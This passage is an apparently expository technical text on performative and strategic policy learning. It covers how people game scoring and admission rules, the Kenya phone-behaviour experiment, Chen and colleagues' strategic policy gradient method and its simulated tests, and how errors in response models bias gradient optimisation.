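With b = 10, c = 4 and s = 1, the share rises from 27% at Δ = 0.3 to 50% at 0.4 and 73% at 0.5. As s approaches zero, the curve becomes a jump at Δ = 0.4, where the response term is undefined.

The same curve would result if everyone judged correctly but their costs varied. Data on how many people study can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference usually doesn't matter for predicting the response to a small policy change. It does matter if the institution starts explaining its rule, because an explanation reduces mistakes but doesn't change costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues, who attribute the noise to mistakes, compared the optimal rules for a broad class of response models. They found that the rule based on exact best responses makes qualified people spend the most effort to be accepted. An institution that expects every qualified applicant to reach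 the cutoff exactly has no reason to set it lower than they can reach.

The harm gaming does also depends on how much people differ in their responses. If everyone who faces a scoring rule sends 25 extra text messages a week, the institution can subtract 25 and its ranking of people is unchanged. If some send 50 extra and others none, the count no longer shows who would have sent many messages anyway. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that Kenyans at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their phone habits than those at the 10th.

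### The experiment in Kenya

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. The Kenya experiment comes close, because it measured how real people reacted to many randomly assigned rules. It used a utility model with quadratic costs, which extends the test-score example to many features. In this model, behaviour x moves to x + C⁻¹β, where β lists the rewards for each behaviour and the matrix C holds the costs.

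In the first 19 weeks, about a third of the enrolled participants each week received a flat payment, which let the researchers record their normal habits. The researchers offered the others a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent after 6 p.m. In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for imitating, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly chose whether to assess them with an ordinary algorithm or one adjusted for the estimated difficulty of changing each behaviour, and whether to show them its formula.

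The estimated costs imply that paying people one US cent per action leads them to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer. The adjusted rule cut the deduction to 0.11 cents and left the reward for calls almost unchanged.

When participants could see the formula, the ordinary rule's typical error across income, intelligence and phone activity rose from $4.00 to $4.93, while the adjusted rule's error was $4.31. An earlier version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives a revised figure of 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) for the performance the adjusted rules lose to transparency, compared with 23% (5.9 points) for the ordinary rules. The adjustment therefore removed 59% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from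 roughly 22% to 96%, so the benefit is very probably real but its size is uncertain.

The experiment also tested the response model's forecasts. For the three outcomes together, the model predicted that the adjusted rule's error would be $0.49 smaller than the ordinary rule's, and the actual difference was $0.62. For income alone, it predicted a difference of $0.83, and the actual difference was $0.21. The model correctly predicted which rule would do better both times, but it predicted the size of the improvement poorly. The income comparison uses only 165 weekly observations, so part of the gap between the predicted and actual income differences may be due to chance.

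Participants' reactions were noisy too. When they could not see the formula, those asked to act like high earners made 6.6 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, both of which the rule penalised. When they could see it, they made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. The standard errors are between 9 and 16, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero, but we would expect this pattern if people want the reward and misjudge how to get it.

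Two features of the study limit what a lender can conclude from it. The researchers chose outcomes partly because the ordinary and adjusted rules differed noticeably for them, which, as they acknowledge, favours outcomes sensitive to gaming. The adjustment was also applied to a weak predictor. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores to begin with, and the typical error was larger than the average weekly payout of about $3.

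Björkegren and colleagues recognise that few institutions can pay people for months to game a rule, so they also asked experts and online workers how much people would change each habit for a given payment. The response model predicted that a rule for income built from these answers would achieve about four fifths of the improvement possible with the costs measured in the experiment. It predicted no improvement from a survey-based rule for intelligence, where there was little to gain. The researchers did not try either rule on participants.

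### When the best rule is a lottery

When nobody reacts to the policy, the best rule is a cutoff that treats everyone whose expected treatment effect is positive and nobody else. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) shows that a cutoff can stop being the best rule when people react, depending on who reacts. Suppose the cutoff treats everyone who reports a high value of some feature and nobody who reports a low one. Some people would switch their report if the rule changed slightly. If the average treatment effect among them is zero or positive, the cutoff satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum, and it is the best rule if performative value is also concave. If their average effect is negative, the best rule may treat people with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A cutoff remains best in the paper's model of insurance discounts for drivers, but randomising is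 better in its model of coupons.

A small calculation shows why coupons can have this effect. Of 100 visitors to an online shop, 50 are hesitant and always leave without paying for what is in their basket. A coupon persuades them to buy, which earns the shop 4 each. The other 50 would pay the full price, so a coupon worth 5 to them costs the shop 5. They can pretend to hesitate by abandoning their baskets, at an inconvenience that varies evenly between 0 and 5. If the shop sends coupons to a share δ of those who abandon their baskets, then a share δ of the loyal customers find it worthwhile to pretend, and the shop's profit from the coupons is

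200δ − 250δ².

Sending a coupon to everyone who abandons a basket loses 50, and sending none earns nothing. The best share to send coupons to is δ = 0.4, which earns 40. A shop that followed only the direct term, 200 − 250δ, would settle at δ = 0.8 and earn nothing. To find the best share, the shop needs a response model that predicts that the additional people abandoning baskets are loyal customers, not just how many there are.

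Chen and colleagues cite this result as a reason to learn probabilities of treatment and not just cutoffs, though they note that the paper's own optimisation method works with only a single feature. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising a rule defeats a main purpose of transparency, telling people how the institution evaluates them. The shop could publish the 40% chance, but a customer who got no coupon still could not learn why someone with an identical basket got one.

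## The strategic policy gradient algorithm

To improve the policy, Chen and colleagues combine a classifier that predicts what people will report given the offers they face, an estimate of the treatment effect, and a neural network that makes the decisions. They call the method the strategic policy gradient and designed it for policies with thousands of parameters.

### What one applicant sees of the policy

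The method divides each person's features into two parts. The changeable feature u takes a few discrete values, such as five bands of a language score. The fixed features v are those the person can't alter in time, such as age, school and earlier grades. The policy π(u, v) gives the probability of treatment (here, admission) for each combination. An applicant with fixed features v can choose only among the values of u, so the part of the policy that matters to them is the evaluation vector

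ζ(v) = [π(1, v), π(2, v), …, π(5, v)].

One applicant might face (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9) and have good reason to study, while an applicant from another school might face (0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and have little reason to.

Chen and colleagues assume that the policy affects a person's report only through this vector. People must therefore know their own offers, either because the institution publishes its policy or because consultants work it out from past decisions. They must also ignore the offers made to others. Under this assumption, the response model depends on only as many numbers as u has values, however many parameters the policy has. Chen and colleagues recommend using 5 to 20 values.

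The change also yields far more varied data. Thirty deployments of a network with 1,351 parameters provide only 30 different values of θ, far too few to learn how behaviour varies in 1,351 directions. But if 3,000 people apply in each round and no two share the same fixed features, those deployments provide up to 90,000 different evaluation vectors. People also do not react to θ itself. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their weights, changes θ but leaves every decision the same.

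From these assumptions Chen and colleagues derive

p(u, v; θ) = p(u | ζ(v)) p(v).

The policy doesn't affect p(v), so the institution doesn't have to model the fixed features. But the formula also assumes that people with the same evaluation vector have the same probability of reporting any given u, whatever their fixed features. This assumption fails if some schools teach languages better than others. It also fails in the paper's simulations, which draw each person's original u from a distribution that depends on v. Two simulated people with the same evaluation vector can report different values of u because they started with different values.

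In the appendix, while describing a baseline, Chen and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to give their classifier v as well as ζ. The gradient calculation hardly changes, because v stays constant when the policy changes. But the classifier they tested then differs slightly from the one in their derivation, and it must separate the effect of the offers from the effect of v, which is possible only if similar people received different offers. Chen and colleagues rely on random starting weights and the randomness of the gradient steps for this variation. Each round brings new applicants, so the variation is unrelated to who applies, as it should be. But there may not be much of it, because the policy changes gradually during a training run and similar applicants in successive rounds see similar offers. Several runs from different starting points would provide more variation but would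 require more deployments.

### The gradient estimate and the two training stages

The chain rule splits the score function into a part that depends on people and a part that depends only on the policy network:

∇θ log p(u | ζ(v)) = Σ_w [∂ log p(u | ζ) / ∂ζ_w] × ∇θ π(w, v),

where the sum runs over all values w of the changeable feature and ∇θ lists the slopes for every parameter in θ. The institution can compute the second factor exactly, since it knows its own network. The classifier, written q, supplies an estimate of the first. For n people with submitted features x_i = (u_i, v_i), the gradient estimate is

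ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i [τ̂(x_i) ∇θ π(x_i) + π(x_i) τ̂(x_i) ∇θ log q(u_i | ζ(v_i))],

where τ̂ is the estimated treatment effect. The first product in the brackets gives the direct term and the second gives the response term.

The earlier college example shows the second product at work. The admission probabilities for low and high scorers were 0.2 and 0.6, the treatment effects were 1 and 2, and the 40% share of high scorers grew by half a percentage point for each point added to the 0.6. The slope of log p is therefore 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for people who report a high score and −0.5/0.6 = −0.83 for the rest. The average of the second product is

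0.4 × (0.6 × 2) × 1.25 − 0.6 × (0.2 × 1) × 0.83 = 0.5,

which matches the response term found before.

Training begins with a warm-up, in which the institution follows only the direct term. In each round it deploys a policy, records reports, decisions and outcomes, updates its estimate of the treatment effect and takes a gradient step. After the last warm-up round it trains the classifier on all the data so far. The classifier's loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log q over the values people reported, which is low when the classifier gave those values high probabilities. From then on the institution follows the full gradient, taking one step per deployment.

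In the paper's listing of the algorithm, the institution never refits the classifier after the warm-up. This seems risky because the classifier then has to extrapolate. The warm-up moves the policy towards treating everyone with a positive treatment effect, and the full gradient then moves it towards quite different offers. Every later round produces data on people's reactions to the new offers anyway, so refitting would be an easy improvement.

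Chen and colleagues also advise against momentum after the warm-up. Most optimisers for neural networks use momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past ones. At a common setting, which keeps 90% of the old average at each step, gradients at least seven steps old carry 48% of the weight. They argue that such gradients can be misleading because the data keep changing with the policy. They recommend the optimiser Adagrad, which uses past gradients only to adjust the size of its steps.

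Some evidence for this concern comes from reinforcement learning. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2021) studies a method that uses a model's own predictions as its targets, so the objective changes as the model learns. The paper compares ordinary momentum with a version that recomputes every old gradient at the current parameters. The recomputation made little difference on ordinary prediction tasks with fixed targets, but significantly reduced the error when the targets moved.

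However, the analogy fits the direct term better than the full gradient. The direct term is the slope of an objective that changes whenever the population does. Performative value V(θ) is a fixed function of θ, so its old gradients go out of date only because θ has moved, as happens when training any neural network. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of their method with and without momentum, and in the loan test they kept a weakened form of momentum for at least part of the training. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which trains an approval policy by differentiating through a simulated population's response, uses AdamW, an optimiser with momentum. Chen and colleagues discard the running average at the end of the warm-up, which still makes sense because the average contains only direct terms until then.

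### The synthetic test

In the first experiment, 3,000 simulated people arrive in each of 100 rounds, the first 30 of which are warm-up. Each person has 20 fixed features and one changeable feature with five levels. They choose the level that maximizes their probability of treatment minus 0.1 for each level moved. Moving up a level also raises the person's treatment effect by 2.5, so it is a real improvement.

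Chen and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first is a cutoff rule that uses the true treatment effects and treats everyone whose effect is positive. The second follows the direct term throughout. The third is their method with a classifier that receives the raw parameters θ instead of the evaluation vector.

| Method | Final performative value | People who change level |
|---|---|---|
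| Strategic policy gradient | 5.23 | 74% |
| Cutoff rule | 2.92 | 38% |
| Direct term only | 2.89 | 31% |
| Classifier with raw parameters | 2.76 | 24% |

These are averages over ten random seeds, with standard errors of at most 0.06, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The gap comes from where people stop climbing. For example, a person's treatment effects at the five levels might be −4, −1.5, 1, 3.5 and 6. Under the cutoff rule, this person climbs from the bottom to the third level, where treatment becomes certain, and the institution gains 1. If the institution offered treatment only at the top level, the person would climb all the way at a cost of 0.4, and the institution would gain 6. The direct term can't lead to this policy because it holds the population fixed, and in a fixed population treating someone whose effect is 1 is always better than refusing them.

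The same reasoning gives the best possible policy without training, which is to treat only the people who reach the top level and whose effect there is positive. Everyone this rule would treat climbs to the top, because even the longest climb costs only 0.4. No policy can do better, since each person's effect is highest at the top. With weights for the fixed features drawn as Chen and colleagues describe, this rule is typically worth about 5.3. So their method found a nearly optimal policy without knowing how people would respond, which is a good result for a network with 1,351 parameters. The final value barely changed when they set the cost per level to 0.05 or 0.15 (5.19 and 5.21), as expected, since the longest climb still costs less than 1.

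But a problem with such a simple solution is not a hard test, and the comparison methods are weak. The classifier with raw parameters had only 30 different values of θ to learn from. It found almost no response, so its policy stayed roughly where the warm-up had left it. This failure supports using evaluation vectors, but almost any method would have failed with that input.

Chen and colleagues did not run any zeroth-order methods, which compare the total payoffs of trial deployments without modelling the response. They argue that such methods are far too inefficient with thousands of parameters because they reduce each round's data to a single number. This is true of a search over network weights, but the institution could instead compare five simple rules. Rule k, for k from 1 to 5, would treat people who have a positive treatment effect and have reached at least level k. The first is the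 cutoff rule and the fifth is the best policy, so five deployments and a reasonable estimate of treatment effects would be enough to find the best policy.

The experiments also did not include a structural baseline, a method that fits a utility model. The simulated people maximise a utility with a single unknown cost, so a utility model of the right form would have only that cost to estimate. This would have given it an unfair advantage, but the comparison would have shown how many more deployments the flexible classifier needs. Testing a utility model with the wrong form of cost would have been even more interesting, since avoiding that kind of mistake is the main reason to use a classifier.

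In two further simulations, people choose less exactly. In one, they misjudge the probabilities of treatment by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other, they choose each level with a probability proportional to exp(5 × utility). If treatment were available only at the top, about 90% of the people at the bottom would still move to the top, and the rest would be spread over the other levels. Chen and colleagues found that their method still worked well in both cases, though they compared it only with the cutoff rule. It also worked about equally well with a Gaussian process as the classifier. These tests show that the method doesn't depend on perfect rationality, but they don't test its central assumption that people react only to their own offers, because the simulated people all behave that way.

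### Steering people to fixed levels

Many changeable features are continuous, such as a score from 0 to 100, so an applicant could aim for any value. Chen and colleagues suggest simplifying people's choices by making the policy piecewise constant, so that everyone with the same fixed features and a score in the same band gets the same probability. Suppose the bands are 0–59, 60–79 and 80–100. An applicant who improves from 50 to 60 gains nothing more until they reach 80. If people prefer the smaller of two changes that bring the same probability, this applicant will stop at exactly 60 or 80.

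To prove this in general, suppose someone moves up into the interior of a band. The lower edge offers the same probability for a smaller change, so the person would have preferred to stop there. By the same argument, someone who moves down stops just below the upper edge of a band. Everyone who moves therefore ends up at an edge or right next to one, whatever their exact cost function.

Banding also avoids moving cutoffs, where the two terms of the gradient may not exist. With fixed bands, training changes only the probability attached to each band, so the share of applicants in each band changes gradually if costs vary between applicants.

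Real people are less precise than this. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite earlier studies of credit scores and restaurant ratings that show no clear jumps at the cutoffs. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) found that incomes in South African tax records cluster loosely around tax thresholds. In their model, people can't pick an exact income and have to choose among scattered opportunities near their target. Small firms that paid a tax practitioner clustered more tightly, presumably because they had better control over the income they reported. Applicants have less control over their test scores than firms have over their accounts, so some who aim for 60 will get 57 and others 64.

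The classifier can handle this because it predicts the band people end up in, not the score they aimed for. The treatment effect estimates are more vulnerable, because an applicant who stopped at 60 and one who always scored 78 are in the same band but may benefit differently from admission, and the mix of the two depends on the policy.

Chen and colleagues say they can't characterise precisely how discretisation affects the gradient, and they examined it by simulation. The changeable feature had 15 or 50 true levels, which the institution sorted into 2 to 10 groups. With ten groups, the final value was almost as high as in the original test when there were 15 true levels, and about 0.5 lower when there were 50. With three to five groups, the final value depended mainly on the number of groups and hardly on the number of true levels. Finer groups need more data, and the warm-up with ten groups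 took 90 rounds instead of 30. Either warm-up would be too long for an institution that changes its policy once a year, such as a college.

### The loan test

The second experiment takes applicants' fixed features directly from 307,508 real loan records. Chen and colleagues created the changeable feature, a credit score with ten levels, by fitting a fairly simple model of default to the data. They simulated the applicants' reactions with the same kind of utility as before. The policy network has 25,741 parameters and trains for 300 rounds, including 100 of warm-up.

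| Cost per level | Cutoff rule | Direct term only | Strategic policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 174,000 | 235,000 | 351,000 |
| 0.15 | 174,000 | 228,000 | 348,000 |
| 0.2 | 171,000 | 226,000 | 308,000 |

The table shows the final average revenue per application. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the amounts, which mean little because in this simulation a repaid loan earns the bank the full amount of the loan and a default loses four times as much.

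At a cost of 0.1 per level, climbing from the lowest score to the highest costs 0.9, which is less than a guaranteed loan is worth. The best policy is again to lend only at the top score, to applicants who are profitable there. The problem is harder at a cost of 0.2. No applicant will climb more than five levels for a loan, and climbing five leaves them no net gain, so the bank has to set different requirements for different applicants. At this cost, the strategic policy gradient earned 36% more than the direct term alone, compared with 49% more at 0.1, and its results fluctuated more during training. Chen and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to the classifier's learning problem, which is harder when fewer people move. They also report that at higher costs, such as 0.3, their method behaves much like one that ignores the response, as it should when hardly anyone reacts.

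Part of the advantage depends on when training stops. At a cost of 0.2, the value of the policy that followed the direct term peaked at 253,000 and then fell. The strategic policy gradient peaked at 313,000, so comparing peaks shrinks the gap from 82,000 to 60,000. A bank wouldn't know the best moment to stop, but it could notice falling revenue and go back to an earlier policy.

The cutoff rule used the true treatment effects, which no bank would know. When Chen and colleagues gave it effects estimated from data collected under a constant policy, its value fell from 174,000 to about 129,000. The two gradient methods had to estimate the effects throughout and still did better.

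The most important assumption in this test is that raising an applicant's score makes them more likely to repay. In the simulation, an applicant's probability of repaying is 0.4 times the prediction of a more accurate model plus 0.6 times the score after any change. Raising the score by one level therefore makes repayment 6 percentage points more likely and increases the bank's expected revenue by 30% of the loan. Because this benefit is so large, a method that gets people to raise their scores is bound to do well.

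In their slides for *Practical Performative Policy Learning*, Chen and Li distinguish two kinds of loan applicant. One hides debts to look safer, and the other becomes safer by selling risky assets. The method is for the second kind, and they assume that the bank can verify what applicants submit. If applicants could raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, a policy that pushed everyone to the top score would leave the bank unable to use the score to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

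### When the treatment effect moves with the policy

The gradient estimate includes a term for how the policy changes the features people submit, but no term for how it changes the treatment effect. Chen and colleagues assume that people who submit features x have an expected treatment effect of τ(x) under any policy. Their simulations satisfy this assumption by construction. Two applicants with the same fixed features and the same final score are equally likely to repay, even if one started with that score and the other worked to reach it.

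Munro (2020), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, an earlier version of the paper on coupons, instead lets the treatment effect depend on the policy, because the policy influences who submits which features. This adds a term to the gradient. In the earlier coupon example, a coupon earns the shop 4 from each of the 50 hesitant visitors and loses 5 on a loyal customer. If the shop sends coupons to a share δ of those who abandon their baskets, the same share of the 50 loyal customers pretend to hesitate. The number of abandoned baskets is then N = 50(1 + δ), and the average effect of a coupon is τ = (4 − 5δ)/(1 + δ). The slope of the shop's profit δNτ has three parts:

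Nτ + δN′τ + δNτ′,

where a prime marks a derivative with respect to δ. At the best share, δ = 0.4, these parts are 100, 29 and −129, which add up to zero. The strategic policy gradient includes only the first two. It would therefore estimate a slope of 129 and keep sending more coupons until τ reached zero at δ = 0.8, the same unprofitable share to which the direct term alone leads. The error remains even if the classifier predicts the number of abandoned baskets perfectly and the shop re-estimates the effect of a coupon in every round.

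The size of the missing term depends on why people change. The term is zero if studying makes every applicant better prepared in the same way. It is large if the people who find it easiest to change are also those the institution gains least from treating, as with the loyal customers.

Munro looked for such a shift among real people, in two surveys of 316 online workers each. Both surveys included an optional algebra question, and the second paid a $1 bonus for the right answer. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 59% overall, and from 29% to 48% among people who said they did not like mathematics. Munro then imagined a planner who gives calculators to those who answer correctly, with a benefit of 5 for each recipient who likes mathematics and a loss of 6 for each who doesn't. The average effect among people with correct answers fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The rise in correct answers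 is far too large to be chance, but the sampling error in the change of the average effect is about 0.6, many times the change. An institution could also let its estimate of the treatment effect depend on the evaluation vector and include that dependence when it differentiates, but it would need far more outcome data than this to detect such a shift.

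## Bias from a wrong response model

The strategic policy gradient takes its response term from a classifier. If the classifier is wrong, the average of the gradient estimates differs from the true gradient. Drawing more samples from the same model does not remove this difference, called gradient bias. The harm from this bias depends on the source of the error and on how much of the calculation relies on the model.

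### Three sources of error

Suppose the seller's demand is curved, so that customers buy 10 − θ²/10 units a day at a margin of θ, for margins between 0 and 10. The best margin is 5.8, at which the seller earns 38.5 a day. The seller can miss this margin in three ways.

One is misspecification. The seller fits a straight line, but no straight line matches the curve. The mismatch can be almost harmless. A line through the average sales at margins of 2 and 8 is 11.6 − θ, and the best margin for that line is also 5.8. But a line through the averages at margins of 1 and 3 is 10.3 − 0.4θ. Its best margin is above 10, so the seller charges 10 and sells nothing.

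Too little data can also make the response model wrong. Suppose the seller fits a curve of the right shape, a − cθ², to 100 days at a margin of 1 and 100 days at a margin of 3. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, the estimate of c has a standard error of about 0.055, while the true value is 0.1. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the seller sets a margin of 8.4 and makes a profit of about 24. With 10,000 days at each margin, the standard error falls to 0.0055.

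The last error is using a model to predict responses to policies far from those that produced its data. A flexible model might match demand perfectly between margins of 1 and 3 and then level off, predicting sales of 9.1 at every higher margin. The seller would again charge 10. To correct the error, the seller has to try higher margins, because neither more days at margins of 1 to 3 nor a more flexible model would help. Chen and colleagues' classifier is exposed to this error because it learns only from the warm-up policies.

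### How model error becomes gradient bias

The response term is the average of payoff × s, where s is the score function of the true population. A response model supplies a different score function, ŝ. If the institution averages over people who really reacted to the current policy, then

bias = E[payoff × ŝ] − E[payoff × s] = E[payoff × (ŝ − s)].

When no payoff is larger than B in absolute value, the bias is at most B times the average size of ŝ − s.

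The score function is a derivative with respect to the policy, so the bias depends on errors in the model's slope, which can be large even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose the share of applicants who get a high score rises by 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point in their chance of admission. A fitted curve follows the true share, but with a small ripple that repeats every percentage point. If the ripple is 0.1 percentage points high, every prediction is within 0.1 percentage points of the true share. But the ripple's slope reaches 0.63 in both directions, so where it slopes down most steeply, it outweighs the true slope of 0.5. At those policies, the model wrongly predicts that raising the chance of admission lowers the share of high scores. This error would barely change the classifier's cross-entropy loss.

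Smooth models limit the problem. If the prediction error never exceeds δ, and the slope of the error changes at a rate of at most M, then the slope error is at most √(2δM), except near the ends of the range. With δ = 0.001 and M = 2, this bound is 0.063. Because of the square root, the institution must make δ 100 times smaller to make the bound 10 times smaller.

### A demand slope of 0.5 instead of 1

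The original seller's customers buy 10 − θ units at margin θ, so the seller earns at most 25, at a margin of 5. The seller believes that raising the margin by 1 reduces sales by only half a unit. The profit lost through this mistake depends on what else the seller takes from the model.

Suppose the seller deploys a margin, counts the actual sales and uses the model only for the response term. The direct term, 10 − θ, is then correct, and the estimated response term is −0.5θ. Gradient ascent stops where 10 − 1.5θ = 0, which gives a margin of 6.67 and a profit of 22.2.

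Now suppose the seller fits the model to sales at a margin of 2, where customers buy 8 units, and then optimises without further deployments. The fitted model is 9 − 0.5θ, under which the best margin is 9, so the seller sets that margin. The seller expects to sell 4.5 units and earn 40.5, but sells one unit and earns 9.

Both sellers have the same wrong slope. For the offline seller, this also causes an error in the predicted level of demand, and that error grows with distance from the last data. At margin θ, the model overestimates sales by 0.5(θ − 2), which biases the direct term as well. At a margin of 9, the response term contributes 4.5 to the bias and the direct term contributes 3.5, which fresh data would remove.

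| Estimated slope | Margin with fresh data | Profit | Margin with the offline model | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 (correct) | 5.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 3.0 | 21.0 |

For the offline seller, halving the slope is much worse than doubling it, because a seller who underestimates the response moves far from the data, where the model is least accurate.

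The offline seller can recover by deploying the new margin and matching the model to the resulting sales, then repeating. If the slope stays at 0.5 and only the level changes, the recommended margins run 9, 5.5, 7.25, 6.4 and eventually settle at 6.67, the same margin as with fresh data. The seller can do better by refitting the slope too, using the data from the bad deployment. Sales of 8 at a margin of 2 and of 1 at a margin of 9 give a slope of 1.

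### Where biased gradient ascent stops

The same reasoning works for policies with many parameters. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analyse gradient methods whose every step uses the true gradient plus a bias and random noise. Leave out the noise at first, and write the estimate as g = V′ + b, where V′ is the true gradient of performative value and b is the bias. If the slope of V changes at a rate of at most K, a step of size η changes the value by at least

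η V′·g − (K/2) η² |g|².

For step sizes up to 1/K, the second part is at most η|g|²/2. Substituting g = V′ + b then gives

improvement ≥ (η/2) × (|V′|² − |b|²).

Each step improves the policy as long as the bias is smaller than the true gradient. A crude response model is enough when the policy is still far from a good one, because the gradient is large there. Improvement is no longer guaranteed once the gradient has shrunk to the size of the bias.

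Adding up the improvements over T steps, and allowing for noise with variance s², gives a limit on the average squared gradient along the way:

average |V′|² ≤ 2(V_max − V_start)/(ηT) + ηKs² + average |b|².

Taking more steps shrinks the first part, and using smaller steps or larger samples shrinks the second. None of these changes affects the third, so the method reaches only a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the policy's true gradient is zero. Ajalloeian and Stich show that this can't be improved in general, since the method may stop where the bias cancels the gradient. The seller stops at 6.67 because the true slope there is −3.33 and the bias is 3.33.

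The profit lost also depends on the curvature of V. If V curves downwards at a rate of at least μ, a policy with gradient V′ falls short of the best by at most |V′|²/(2μ). For the seller μ is 2, which gives 3.33²/4 = 2.8, exactly the profit lost. Small errors lose little profit because the bias is squared in this bound. For example, a slope of 0.9 instead of 1 leads to a margin of 5.26 and loses 0.07. The same bias does more harm on a flatter objective. Ajalloeian and Stich give an extreme example in which the loss is never steeper than 1 and the bias is a constant 2. The bias exceeds the gradient everywhere, so the parameter diverges to infinity.

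They also prove that the method still reaches a stationary point, but takes longer, if the bias never exceeds a fixed fraction, less than one, of the true gradient. Response models rarely satisfy this condition, because the direct and response terms cancel at the best policy but each may be large. For the seller they are 5 and −5, so a 10% error in the response term leaves a bias of 0.5 where the true gradient is zero.

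A more promising approach is to reduce the bias during training. The inequality contains the average squared bias over all steps, so early errors matter less over time if the institution keeps refitting its model. If the squared bias at step t is proportional to 1/t, its average over 1,000 steps is under 1% of its initial value. The model need not be accurate everywhere, because a straight line fitted close to the current margin gives nearly the right slope even when demand is curved. However, the seller must keep varying the margin to fit this line.

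Other theorems describe the bias differently. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* that each new paper on biased SGD makes its own assumptions, and they map how these are related. They also give examples in which biased estimates outperform unbiased ones, so an institution shouldn't reject a response model merely because it is biased.

### Optimising a fitted model directly

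The plug-in method of Lin and Zrnic directly adopts the best policy for the fitted distribution map, without gradual steps. Like the offline seller, an institution that uses this method relies entirely on the model, but it first tries a wide range of random policies.

Their central theorem concerns excess risk, the difference between the performative risk of the chosen policy and that of the best one. Suppose the fitted model misjudges no policy's risk by more than Δ. Then

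true risk of the chosen policy
≤ its predicted risk + Δ
≤ predicted risk of the best policy + Δ
≤ true risk of the best policy + 2Δ.

The middle step holds because the institution chose the policy with the lowest predicted risk. Lin and Zrnic then split Δ in two by introducing the model that the fitting procedure would settle on with unlimited data:

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

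The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all policies, between the true risk and the risk that this limiting model predicts. The statistical error is the largest gap between the limiting model and the one fitted to the sample. Only the statistical error shrinks with more data, roughly as 1/√n.

They illustrate the set-up with a forecaster whose forecast θ, between 0 and 1, influences a coin toss. The coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², but the forecaster fits the simpler model 0.5 + bθ. With forecasts spread evenly over the range, the fitted b is 0.175. The best forecast under this wrong model is 0.635, while the actual best forecast is 0.634. The theorem's bound on the excess squared error is 0.05, but the actual excess is less than a millionth.

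If the last coefficient is 0.2 instead of 0.1, b settles at 0.25 and the best forecast under the fitted model is 0.75. The true best forecast is now 1, and the excess is 0.019, against a limit of 0.1. If the forecaster tries only forecasts below 0.5, b settles at 0.175 and the excess rises to 0.029. The limiting model is the best fit for the policies that the institution tried, so the misspecification error depends on those policies as well as on the model family.

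The theorem's bound is often loose because it uses the largest error at any policy. An error that is the same for all policies doesn't affect the choice. The choice suffers when the model overestimates the profit of the chosen policy by more than that of the best one. The offline seller's model overestimates profit by 7.5 at the best margin, but by 31.5 at the margin it recommends. Optimisation tends to produce this pattern because policies with overestimated profits are more likely to be chosen.

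Lin and Zrnic also express the misspecification error in terms of how people respond. If 95% of applicants respond as the model predicts, the other 5% respond in any way, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then misspecification adds at most 0.2 to the excess risk. This is a weak guarantee for a model that is right about nearly everyone. In another case, a bank overlooks one feature that applicants can change. If the bank drew the weights in its trial policies independently of each other, its estimates for the other features remain correct, and the error is proportional to the effect it overlooked. If its trials always rewarded savings and credit cards together, and it overlooked one of them, it would attribute that feature's effect to the other.

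Ordinary measures of uncertainty do not reveal misspecification. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, prove central limit theorems for the plug-in method, which let an institution put a confidence interval around its chosen policy. But the estimates centre on the best policy for the limiting model. In the second coin example, the interval would narrow around 0.75 as data accumulate, even though the best forecast is 1.

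A better method can't always remove the remaining error either. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study institutions that have data only from before deployment. In one of their examples, a navigation app calls a road busy, drivers avoid it, and the probability of heavy traffic there falls to a fraction *a* of its earlier value. If the app's makers know *a*, they can use the old data to estimate any classifier's error rate without bias. If they know *a* only approximately, part of the error remains no matter how large the sample is, and Kirev and colleagues prove a matching lower bound.

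### When a wrong model beats having no model

One can avoid relying on a wrong model by trying policies and comparing their results. Lin and Zrnic compare their plug-in method with a bandit algorithm, which tries a range of policies and concentrates its trials on the promising ones. The bandit algorithm has no misspecification error, but its excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of policy parameters. With d = 5, halving this figure takes 64 times as much data, whereas the plug-in method needs four times as much to halve its statistical error.

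A rough calculation shows how long the wrong model stays ahead. Suppose its excess risk is a fixed remainder plus 1/√n, and that of the bandit is n^(−1/(d+1)), with all other constants set to 1. The wrong model then does better up to about these sample sizes:

| Excess risk that remains with unlimited data | 2 policy parameters | 5 policy parameters | 10 policy parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never better | 660 | 540,000 |
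| 0.1 | 200 | 940,000 | 100 billion |
| 0.01 | 700,000 | 1 trillion | 10²² |

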